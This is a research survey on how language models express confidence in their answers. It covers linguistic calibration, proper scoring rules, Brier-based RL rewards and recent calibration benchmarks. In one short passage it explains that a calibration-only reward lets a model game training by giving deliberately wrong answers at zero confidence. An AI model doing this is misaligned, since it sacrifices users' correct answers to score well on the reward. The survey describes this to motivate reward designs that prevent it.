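A prediction that a chatbot's answer is probably wrong helps the user only if the reply says so. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked on this problem with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly, yet it answered 29% of the questions in a confident tone. About 14% of those confident answers were right.

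Their system has three steps:

1. BlenderBot answers the question.
2. A calibrator, a small network trained on 50,000 graded answers, reads BlenderBot's hidden states and estimates the probability that the answer is right.
3. A fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot rewrites the answer. It uses a confident tone if the estimate is above 0.375 and a hedged one ("I'm not sure, but...") otherwise.

The rewriting model needed two rounds of fine-tuning. After the first, a special token in the prompt could set the tone, but changing the tone often changed the answer. Only 57% of BlenderBot's correct answers stayed correct in a confident rewrite. In the second round, the model also received the original answer as input and learned to keep it, which raised this figure to 88%.

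The share of the chatbot's confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while its overall accuracy stayed near 5%. The share rose mainly because the chatbot sounded confident much less often, in 72 of 3,793 answers instead of 1,062. It sounded confident in only about 28 of its roughly 190 correct answers, and hedged on most of the others.

The calibrator's ECE was 1.8%, but BlenderBot's accuracy was so low that a constant estimate of 5% would have had an ECE near zero. A calibrator given only the question did almost as well as the full one. It had probably learned which kinds of question BlenderBot gets wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues later found for larger models.

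### Teaching GPT-3 to rate its own arithmetic

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence after each of its own answers, without a separate calibrator. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differ greatly from people's, so it could not succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as adding, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below some limit. Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, which depend on the number of digits and how the numbers are written. A task at one level is called a sub-task.

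The training questions involved only addition and subtraction, including rounding and simple number sequences. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each sub-task, about 10,000 in total, and labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 solved 44% of a sub-task's questions, all its answers there were labeled "44%", whether they were right or wrong. They acknowledge that such labels can be poor for individual questions. With this method, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. They stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when fitting the labels more closely no longer made the stated confidence a better guide to whether an individual answer was right.

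A second version of the experiment replaced the percentages with five words, each standing for one fifth of the scale. The researchers tried "lowest" to "highest", but the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better, so they used those. GPT-3 learned a five-level code for confidence, which is not evidence that it can use a word like "likely" correctly.

They then tested the model on two kinds of question. The first kind, like the one about prime numbers, had several right answers, and GPT-3's median accuracy was 65%, compared with 21% on the training questions. The second kind involved multiplication and division and was harder than the training questions. To be well calibrated, the model therefore had to be more confident on the first set than in training, and less confident on the second.

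The table compares the percentages GPT-3 stated with three alternatives: its ordinary answer probability, P(True) after training on whether each answer was right, and a constant guess set to the value that scored best on the training questions. Each cell gives the mean squared error (the Brier score) and then the calibration error, both in percent. The calibration error resembles ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

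| Confidence signal | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as a number | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Answer probability | 37.4 / 33.7 | 10.4 / 9.4 |
| Trained P(True) | 33.7 / 38.4 | 11.7 / 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 / 31.1 | 15.3 / 8.5 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best signal for questions with several right answers, though it was still too low on average. Answer probability is a poor measure of confidence on these questions because a model that can name many primes has to divide its probability among them. Trained P(True) avoids this problem but also did badly. Lin and colleagues think it overfitted to the training questions, since they had no way to stop its training early.

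On multiplication and division, stated confidence was the worst of the four on both measures, with more than twice the calibration error of the constant guess. It still carried some information about which answers were right. The constant guess gives every answer the same confidence, so its squared error of 15.3 consists of 0.7 from miscalibration (the square of 0.085, in percent) and 14.6 that depends only on accuracy. For stated confidence, a calibration error of 19.0 adds at least 3.6 to that 14.6, for a total of at least 18.2. Its actual squared error was 15.5, so separating right answers from wrong ones must have lowered it by roughly 2.7 or more.

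The result also depended on the training questions. Training on multiplication and division instead worsened the scores for questions with several right answers to 36.3 and 40.7. Labels above 50% were rare in that training set, and GPT-3 seemed to state only percentages that had appeared as labels.

### Did GPT-3 express uncertainty it already had?

Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had features related to its own uncertainty and learned to put them into words. They point out that 50 labelled examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, gave almost the same calibration as fine-tuning did. Fifty examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so they could hardly have taught the model new features that work on unfamiliar ones. (In this experiment the researchers took a weighted average of the model's five most probable confidence tokens, not the confidence it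 would have written.)

This argument shows that GPT-3 already had some relevant knowledge, but that knowledge could be about arithmetic rather than about itself. A model could learn from any large collection of text that long numbers are harder than short ones and that multiplication is harder than addition. Fifty examples might be enough for it to turn that knowledge into percentages.

The researchers tested for simple rules of this type by fitting a logistic regression to three features of each question: the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a GPT-3 model represents a question and its answer. The scores for stated confidence in this comparison differ from those in the paper's main table. According to an appendix, this is because the main results are for percentages, while this comparison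 uses the version with names. Both sets of scores are below.

| Confidence signal | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as a number | 22.0 / 16.4 | 15.5 / 19.0 |
| Stated confidence, as a name | 29.0 / 24.0 | 12.7 / 10.6 |
| Simple features | 29.7 / 31.2 | 17.7 / 18.5 |
| Linear probe | 31.2 / 30.1 | 14.0 / 14.2 |

The version with names beats the simple features and the probe on every measure, but on questions with several right answers its squared error is only 0.7 points below that of the simple features. The version with numbers has a large lead on those questions, but on multiplication and division it does worse than the probe and has a slightly higher calibration error than the simple features.

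The simple features were also a weak baseline, because the regression was trained only on addition and subtraction and so could not learn how hard multiplication is for GPT-3. The probe's success shows that the embeddings contained information about correctness, but they came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to compare meanings, not from the model that stated its confidence.

The labels are a further reason for doubt, because all answers within a sub-task had the same one. Training therefore never rewarded GPT-3 for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same type of question. GPT-3 is unlikely to have simply copied its answer probability, since its stated confidence correlated only modestly with it. But the results are at least as consistent with GPT-3 basing its confidence on the type of question as with it reporting doubt about a particular answer.

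### Why a proper scoring rule rewards truthful confidence

Lin and colleagues considered reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule more principled than their own method, which was easier to run with OpenAI's tools. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated confidence $q$ once it is known whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the true chance $p$ of being right. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

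$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only at $q = p$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score.

Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, and an answer had a 70% chance of being right. The average penalty would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 0.7, but only 0.3 for stating 1. Training on this penalty would teach a model to claim certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

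Training with a proper scoring rule requires only graded answers, not a target confidence for each. But it can't supply information that the model lacks. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time.

*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model using a version of the Brier score as the training loss, applied to the probabilities the model gives to different confidence levels. The paper proves that this loss is a proper scoring rule. A model trained on a fixed set of confidence tokens could also use other expressions of confidence, but it is an open question how well this carries over to complex conversations. According to the paper, a proper scoring rule does not guarantee good calibration in practice, because calibration also depends on the data, the architecture and the course of training.

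### Adding confidence to the reward for right answers

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

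$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's expected reward is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance $p$ of being right. That reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model can't gain by giving up accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration encourage this. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would bring the problem back. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. The proof requires a penalty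 with an upper limit, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. The classifier in the table is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the first copy's answers are right.

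| Training and confidence signal | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53% | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40% |
| Reward for right answers, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37% | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46% |
| Reward for right answers, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 36% | 53.9% | 0.60 | 42% |
| Reward for right answers, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 7% | 53.9% | 0.58 | 24% |
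| Reward with the Brier term, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3% | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21% |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on both sets of questions, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would get these scores. The Brier term corrected most of this on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement there was mainly in calibration, because the ordinary model's answer probability ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. On the other datasets, stated confidence was the best signal on both measures, but an ECE of 21% is still high.

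In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, stated confidence and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 10%, but the classifier discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Whether stated confidence outperforms a classifier therefore depends on the task, though stated confidence needs one model instead of two.

The trained model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, but the reward improved calibration much more than this analysis did. Removing the analysis raised the model's ECE on HotpotQA from 3% to 9%, while adding one to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 37% to 34%. The trained model was still somewhat overconfident. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidences in different sampled answers to a question with a single right answer often added up to more than 1.

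### Confidence in longer answers

A paragraph makes many claims, so no single number can describe how likely it is to be right. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines calibration by the forecasts people make after reading a model's text. For example, if doctors read case reports written by a calibrated model, the diagnoses they consider 60% likely should be correct 60% of the time.

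They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA rewritten as requests for a paragraph:

1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model merged them into one. A claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs might carry the phrase "I am 90% confident". Llama then trained on these summaries.
2. In reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to answer a related question. It listed the answers that the paragraph suggested and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer.

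In this case, the logarithmic score gives the model no incentive to make deliberate mistakes, because it applies to the correct answer rather than the one the model chose. A paragraph that leads the reader to rule out the correct answer gets the worst possible reward.

Band and colleagues compared their model with a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts with Band and colleagues' model, with equal or better accuracy. Simulated readers' forecasts were also better calibrated on science and biomedical questions, which had not been part of the training. Calibration was also better in an evaluation of biographies of 500 people, in which a program compared each claim with Wikipedia. The model's claims in the biographies were also more often correct, but partly because they were less precise.

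The readers were told to ignore anything they already knew, which real readers would not do. Many of the model's statements of confidence were percentages or similarly clear, so the study provides less evidence about vague phrases, which people may interpret in different ways.

### Too few examples of doubt

Two studies from 2026 show how confidence training can fail when the training data contains too few examples of low confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state in a single reply the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten sampled answers. He registered the method and success criteria in advance. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

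Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but he counted how many sampled answers were correct, not how many matched each other. A user could not do this for a new question because it requires an answer key. Counting correct answers also explains why the ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999, far higher than agreement among samples achieves in other studies.

The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training on wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had high confidence targets, so the model learned to output 95% every time.

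He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%, so it could rank answers but was badly calibrated. Accuracy fell to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers can't be the main cause of the drop, since accuracy had fallen just as much when the training set contained only correct answers.

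*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in reinforcement learning, which can reward only the confidence values that a model states during training. Before this training, the three reasoning models examined, with up to 8 billion parameters, stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses and were usually confident even when wrong.

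Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a model states the confidence value $c_i$, $\eta_i$ the logit of that value, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all values. The gradient, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the logit, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model is right half the time on some type of question but states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the other 1%. Under the Brier penalty, the gradient that favours 0.5 is only 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.05, or 25 times as large. Training therefore shifts the model towards 0.5 slowly, because the model rarely states that value.

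Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and found that the model's confidence still clustered on a few high values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2. These targets still average 0.4, but unlike the labels of Lin and colleagues, they also separate right answers from wrong ones. The training set has equal numbers of responses at each target value,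 and the model does not learn to imitate the reasoning in wrong responses.

| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.719 | 34.4% | 0.657 | 46.9% |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 14.2% | 0.612 | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier term | 0.824 | 14.5% | 0.694 | 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 8.6% | 0.713 | 18.2% |

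Each figure is an average over eight datasets. The combination was best throughout, and CalibSFT also improved four other reinforcement learning methods on both measures. Reinforcement learning alone did better in the table than the paper's argument suggests. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not improve during training, but on the mathematics tests it rose from 0.719 to 0.824. The clustering of confidence values slowed the learning of discrimination but did not prevent it. On tasks other than mathematics, even the best version had an ECE of 18.2%, close to the 21% that Damani and colleagues had found on unfamiliar datasets.

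## Can a model state reliable confidence when simply asked?

Most users of a commercial chatbot can only ask it how sure it is, because they lack the graded answers and access to the model's weights needed to fine-tune it to state its confidence. Two papers from 2023 tested this approach on overlapping sets of models and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chat models state is often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was far too high and of little use for spotting errors.

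### Guesses with a probability attached

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama-2-70B. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Their prompts differed in three respects:

- **Number of guesses.** The model gives one, two or four guesses with a probability for each. The guess with the highest probability counts as its answer.
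- **Stages.** The model gives guesses and probabilities in one reply, or it gives the guesses first and the probabilities when a second message asks for them.
- **Words or numbers.** The model can pick a phrase from a list that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The researchers converted each phrase to a number in two ways, with a survey of 123 people and with the model's measured accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase.

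The table gives GPT-3.5's ECE for most of these prompts. The first row is for the answer probability, which the researchers estimated from ten sampled answers.

| GPT-3.5, ECE | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 14.0% | 25.6% | 45.1% |
| One guess, one stage | 6.8% | 23.4% | 38.9% |
| One guess, two stages | 13.1% | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| One guess after written reasoning, two stages | 11.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
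| Two guesses, one stage | 5.0% | 13.2% | 36.1% |
| Four guesses, one stage | 5.4% | 6.5% | 20.3% |
| Four guesses, two stages | 5.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| Phrase, valued by the survey | 6.2% | 16.6% | 30.6% |
| Phrase, valued by measured accuracy | 5.8% | 6.4% | 12.5% |

When the model gave four guesses with probabilities in one response, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was less than half that of the answer probability on every dataset. With one guess, the advantage was small outside trivia, and on SciQ it disappeared when the model stated its probability in a second message. Phrases did about as well as numbers, but their best result has an unfair advantage because the method uses graded questions from the same dataset to convert phrases into probabilities. For example, if "almost certain" answers on TruthfulQA turn out to be right 45% of the time, the method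 replaces the phrase with 45%.

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they have to consider why they might be wrong. It could also work simply because the guesses exclude one another. Their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, so any probability the model gives to the other guesses leaves less for the first. This would lower confidence on every question, whether or not the first guess was likely to be wrong. GPT-4's results on TriviaQA fit that explanation. It was already well calibrated with one guess, and with four its ECE rose from 2.4% to 4.1%.

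Results for the other models were more mixed. Each cell below shows the ECE of the answer probability, followed by the ECE of stated confidence when the model gave four guesses in one stage.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.8% / 4.1% | 21.9% / 5.6% | 44.5% / 19.8% |
| Claude 1 | 7.4% / 7.5% | 21.6% / 15.1% | 43.2% / 37.2% |
| Claude 2 | 8.9% / 7.2% | 18.1% / 4.8% | 40.9% / 27.4% |
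| Llama-2-70B-chat | 15.1% / 6.9% | 26.6% / 10.5% | 40.5% / 23.1% |

Asking models for their confidence clearly improved calibration, although Claude 1 gained little. Llama 2's calibration improved a good deal, but its stated confidence was a worse guide than answer probability to which answers to keep. Its average accuracy on the questions it was most confident about fell from 0.865 to 0.816 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ. On SciQ, four of the five models scored lower on this measure with stated confidence than with answer probability, although the difference for GPT-4 was tiny. Only GPT-3.5 improved, from 0.752 to 0.763.

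A fitted temperature can improve stated confidence further. With one guess on SciQ, it reduced the ECE of GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 23.4% to 8.4%, but reduced the ECE of its answer probability only from 25.6% to 18.0%. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* that temperature scaling works on logits, and a stated probability is not a logit. Putting stated probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 straight into the softmax formula turns them into 0.73 and 0.27 before any temperature is applied. Taking logarithms of the stated probabilities first avoids this. When Claude 2 sorted spoken commands into 60 types, the corrected method reduced its ECE from 14.5% to 7.2%.

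### Harder questions and a plainer prompt

Xiong and colleagues mostly tested reasoning and professional knowledge. Their eight datasets cover arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP), dates, counting objects, common-sense questions (StrategyQA), sports, professional law and business ethics. In the plain prompt, they asked the model for an answer and its confidence, and explained in one sentence what confidence means.

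| Plain prompt, average over eight datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0% | 0.513 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 46.1% | 0.525 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 43.6% | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7% | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0% | 0.627 |

Most stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, usually at multiples of 5, regardless of the model's accuracy. GPT-4 was clearly the best, but although its AUROC was 0.81 on GSM8K, it was only 0.52 on counting objects, which is close to guessing.

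A low ECE could also be misleading. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the model solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and gave a confidence of 100% every time. Its ECE was therefore just 6.4%, the difference between the two figures. But because right and wrong answers had the same confidence, AUROC was exactly 0.5, and a user could not tell from the confidence which answers were wrong. With the plain prompt, ECE on the same dataset was 31.0%, but AUROC was 0.81, so a user could have picked out many of the mistakes. The reasoning prompt is still the better choice for someone who wants correct answers.

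On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and lowered its ECE from 66% to 10%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell only from about 94% to 90%, so calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose.

Xiong and colleagues tried three other ways of asking:

- Self-probing shows the model its answer in a fresh chat and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.
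- Multi-step prompting asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplies them. Five steps at 95% give 77%.
- The last is Tian and colleagues' request for several guesses.

None of the methods was best everywhere. Self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4, and asking for several guesses did best on GPT-3.5. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, multiplying the confidence stated for each step lowered GPT-3.5's ECE on law questions from 37% to 27% but raised it on GSM8K from 10% to 22%. Multiplying treats the steps as failing independently and any failure as making the answer wrong. Splitting the same solution into more steps also lowers the final confidence.

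### How far the two papers disagree

Both papers tested GPT-3.5 with several guesses, so one can check whether the method also works on Xiong and colleagues' harder questions.

| GPT-3.5, plain prompt / several guesses | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0% / 22.8% | 66.0% / 19.6% | 0.650 / 0.585 |
| Dates | 47.0% / 33.3% | 47.0% / 26.1% | 0.570 / 0.742 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% / 61.3% | 26.0% / 14.0% | 0.528 / 0.613 |
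| Professional law | 45.5% / 42.2% | 44.3% / 16.7% | 0.505 / 0.589 |
| Business ethics | 67.0% / 67.0% | 23.4% / 12.4% | 0.552 / 0.733 |

Replacing the plain prompt lowered ECE on all five datasets, from an average of 41% to 18%, even though the model got fewer answers right on four of them. AUROC rose on four datasets. The gain for dates may be smaller, because the paper gives the plain prompt's AUROC as 0.57 in one table and 0.65 in another. Much of the difference between the two papers' headline results therefore comes from the prompt.

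Much of the remaining difference between Tian and colleagues' results and Xiong and colleagues' comes from the questions they used. Suppose a model always gives its confidence as 90%. Its ECE is 5% on a dataset where it is right 95% of the time, and 45% on one where it is right 45% of the time. With a single guess, GPT-4's ECE in Tian and colleagues' study was 2.4% on trivia, where it was mostly right, but 20.1% on SciQ and 35.0% on TruthfulQA. Xiong and colleagues' average for GPT-4 was 18.0%, so outside trivia, the study known for the favourable conclusion measured errors at least as large. Tian and colleagues say that their experiments cover factual recall, and leave open whether the results extend to reasoning.

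The papers also used different standards. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probability, which was badly calibrated in these models, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was good enough to rely on. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 20.3%, much better than the 45.1% for answer probability, but a user who takes the stated numbers at face value will still be misled.

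After these adjustments, the main remaining problem is discrimination, or telling right answers from wrong ones. Asking for several guesses brought GPT-3.5's average AUROC on the five harder datasets to 0.65, better than 0.56 but still weak. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, agreement among sampled answers discriminated better. Neither paper shows that a 2023 model could reliably flag its own mistakes on difficult questions when asked.

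### Expressions of certainty in the prompt

A model's stated confidence may not reflect an inner estimate, because the model could be copying the confidence phrases that are common in people's writing. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 such expressions to question-answering prompts, including "I'm sure it's", "I think it's" and "Wikipedia says it's". Accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression.

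Expressions of high certainty in the prompt lowered accuracy by 7% compared with expressions of low certainty. Factive verbs, which presuppose that what follows is true (as "know" does), also lowered accuracy, while naming a source raised it. The effect of certainty suggests that models don't treat "I'm sure" as a sign of a reliable speaker. To explain it, Zhou and colleagues examined a widely used training dataset and found that, on question-answering websites, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers and expressions of certainty in questions. A prompt with "I think it's" may therefore resemble text in which an answer follows.

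This experiment makes imitation a plausible source of the model's own stated confidence, but doesn't show this directly because it manipulated what the model read. Xiong and colleagues use imitation to explain why their models often gave round numbers above 80%, which resembles how people write about confidence. They also found that telling a model it was confident or cautious made little difference. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 27.4% after "You are a confident GPT" and 28.1% after "You are a cautious GPT".

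### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models are still overconfident, though less so than older ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered test of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The average combines overconfidence in some cases with underconfidence in others. The table shows average confidence, then accuracy, for four of the models. The logic puzzles come from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the reading questions come from the SAT, a college admission test.

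| Stated confidence / accuracy | Logic puzzles | Reading | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 89% / 34% | 86% / 84% | 95% / 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% / 36% | 79% / 93% | 92% / 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% / 45% | 83% / 99% | 92% / 97% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 97% | 76% / 98% | 83% / 98% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 points on the reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can occur without any special bias, because confidence that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Difficulty is relative to the model. The puzzles were easy for GPT-o3, and it was underconfident on them.

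To vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the correct probability. For a guess $\hat y$ and a margin of $r$ years it is

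$$P = \sum_{i=\hat y - r}^{\hat y + r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The test therefore compares each stated confidence with a known probability, instead of with a single right or wrong outcome.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Models trained to reason at length did much better than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 3.7% compared with 15.0%, and a correlation between stated confidence and true probability of 0.94 compared with 0.48. They also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of replies, compared with 91% for the chat models.

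Memorised life tables could explain part of that advantage. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search all the written reasoning for signs that a model was using figures from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from GPT-o3. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it found almost none in the replies of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 itself, and these two reasoning models still had an ECE of only 4.0% and 6.3%.

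The study also repeated Tian and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than answer probability, but the models had written out their reasoning before answering, which pushes the probability of the final answer towards 1.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Confidence Bench*. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions are about facts that are practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation and the wording of well-known books. The table shows seven of the 15 models. The last column gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score that a model with the same accuracy $a$ would get by stating $a$ as its confidence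 every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

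The benchmark's baseline is 0.1875, the score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The last five models in the table do worse than that. The baseline is misleading for these models because the part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy is largest at 50%, so a model that is right 60% of the time has a harder target than one that guesses. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with a constant confidence. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave useful confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as the constant, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse. The two leading models beat the constant by a wide margin, so their confidence must have separated many right answers from wrong ones. One volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, but a single person is a weak basis for comparing models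 with people.

Most evidence suggests that reasoning improves stated confidence, with some exceptions. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. This held even on factual questions where both kinds were about equally accurate, so higher accuracy cannot be the only cause. The paper attributes the improvement to exploring alternatives and checking results, which lets a model adjust its confidence as it reasons. If so, reasoning works much like asking a model for several guesses, but at greater length.

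But more reasoning does not always help. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions, on which models became worse at declining to answer after further training on reasoning. These findings are compatible because writing out alternatives can give a model grounds for doubt, but training that rewards only right answers leads it to ignore them. A model can also state a suitably low confidence and still answer a question it should have declined.

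### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Earlier work with probes had shown that a model's hidden states contain information about whether it will answer correctly. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why the model's stated confidence reflects so little of this information. They studied Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

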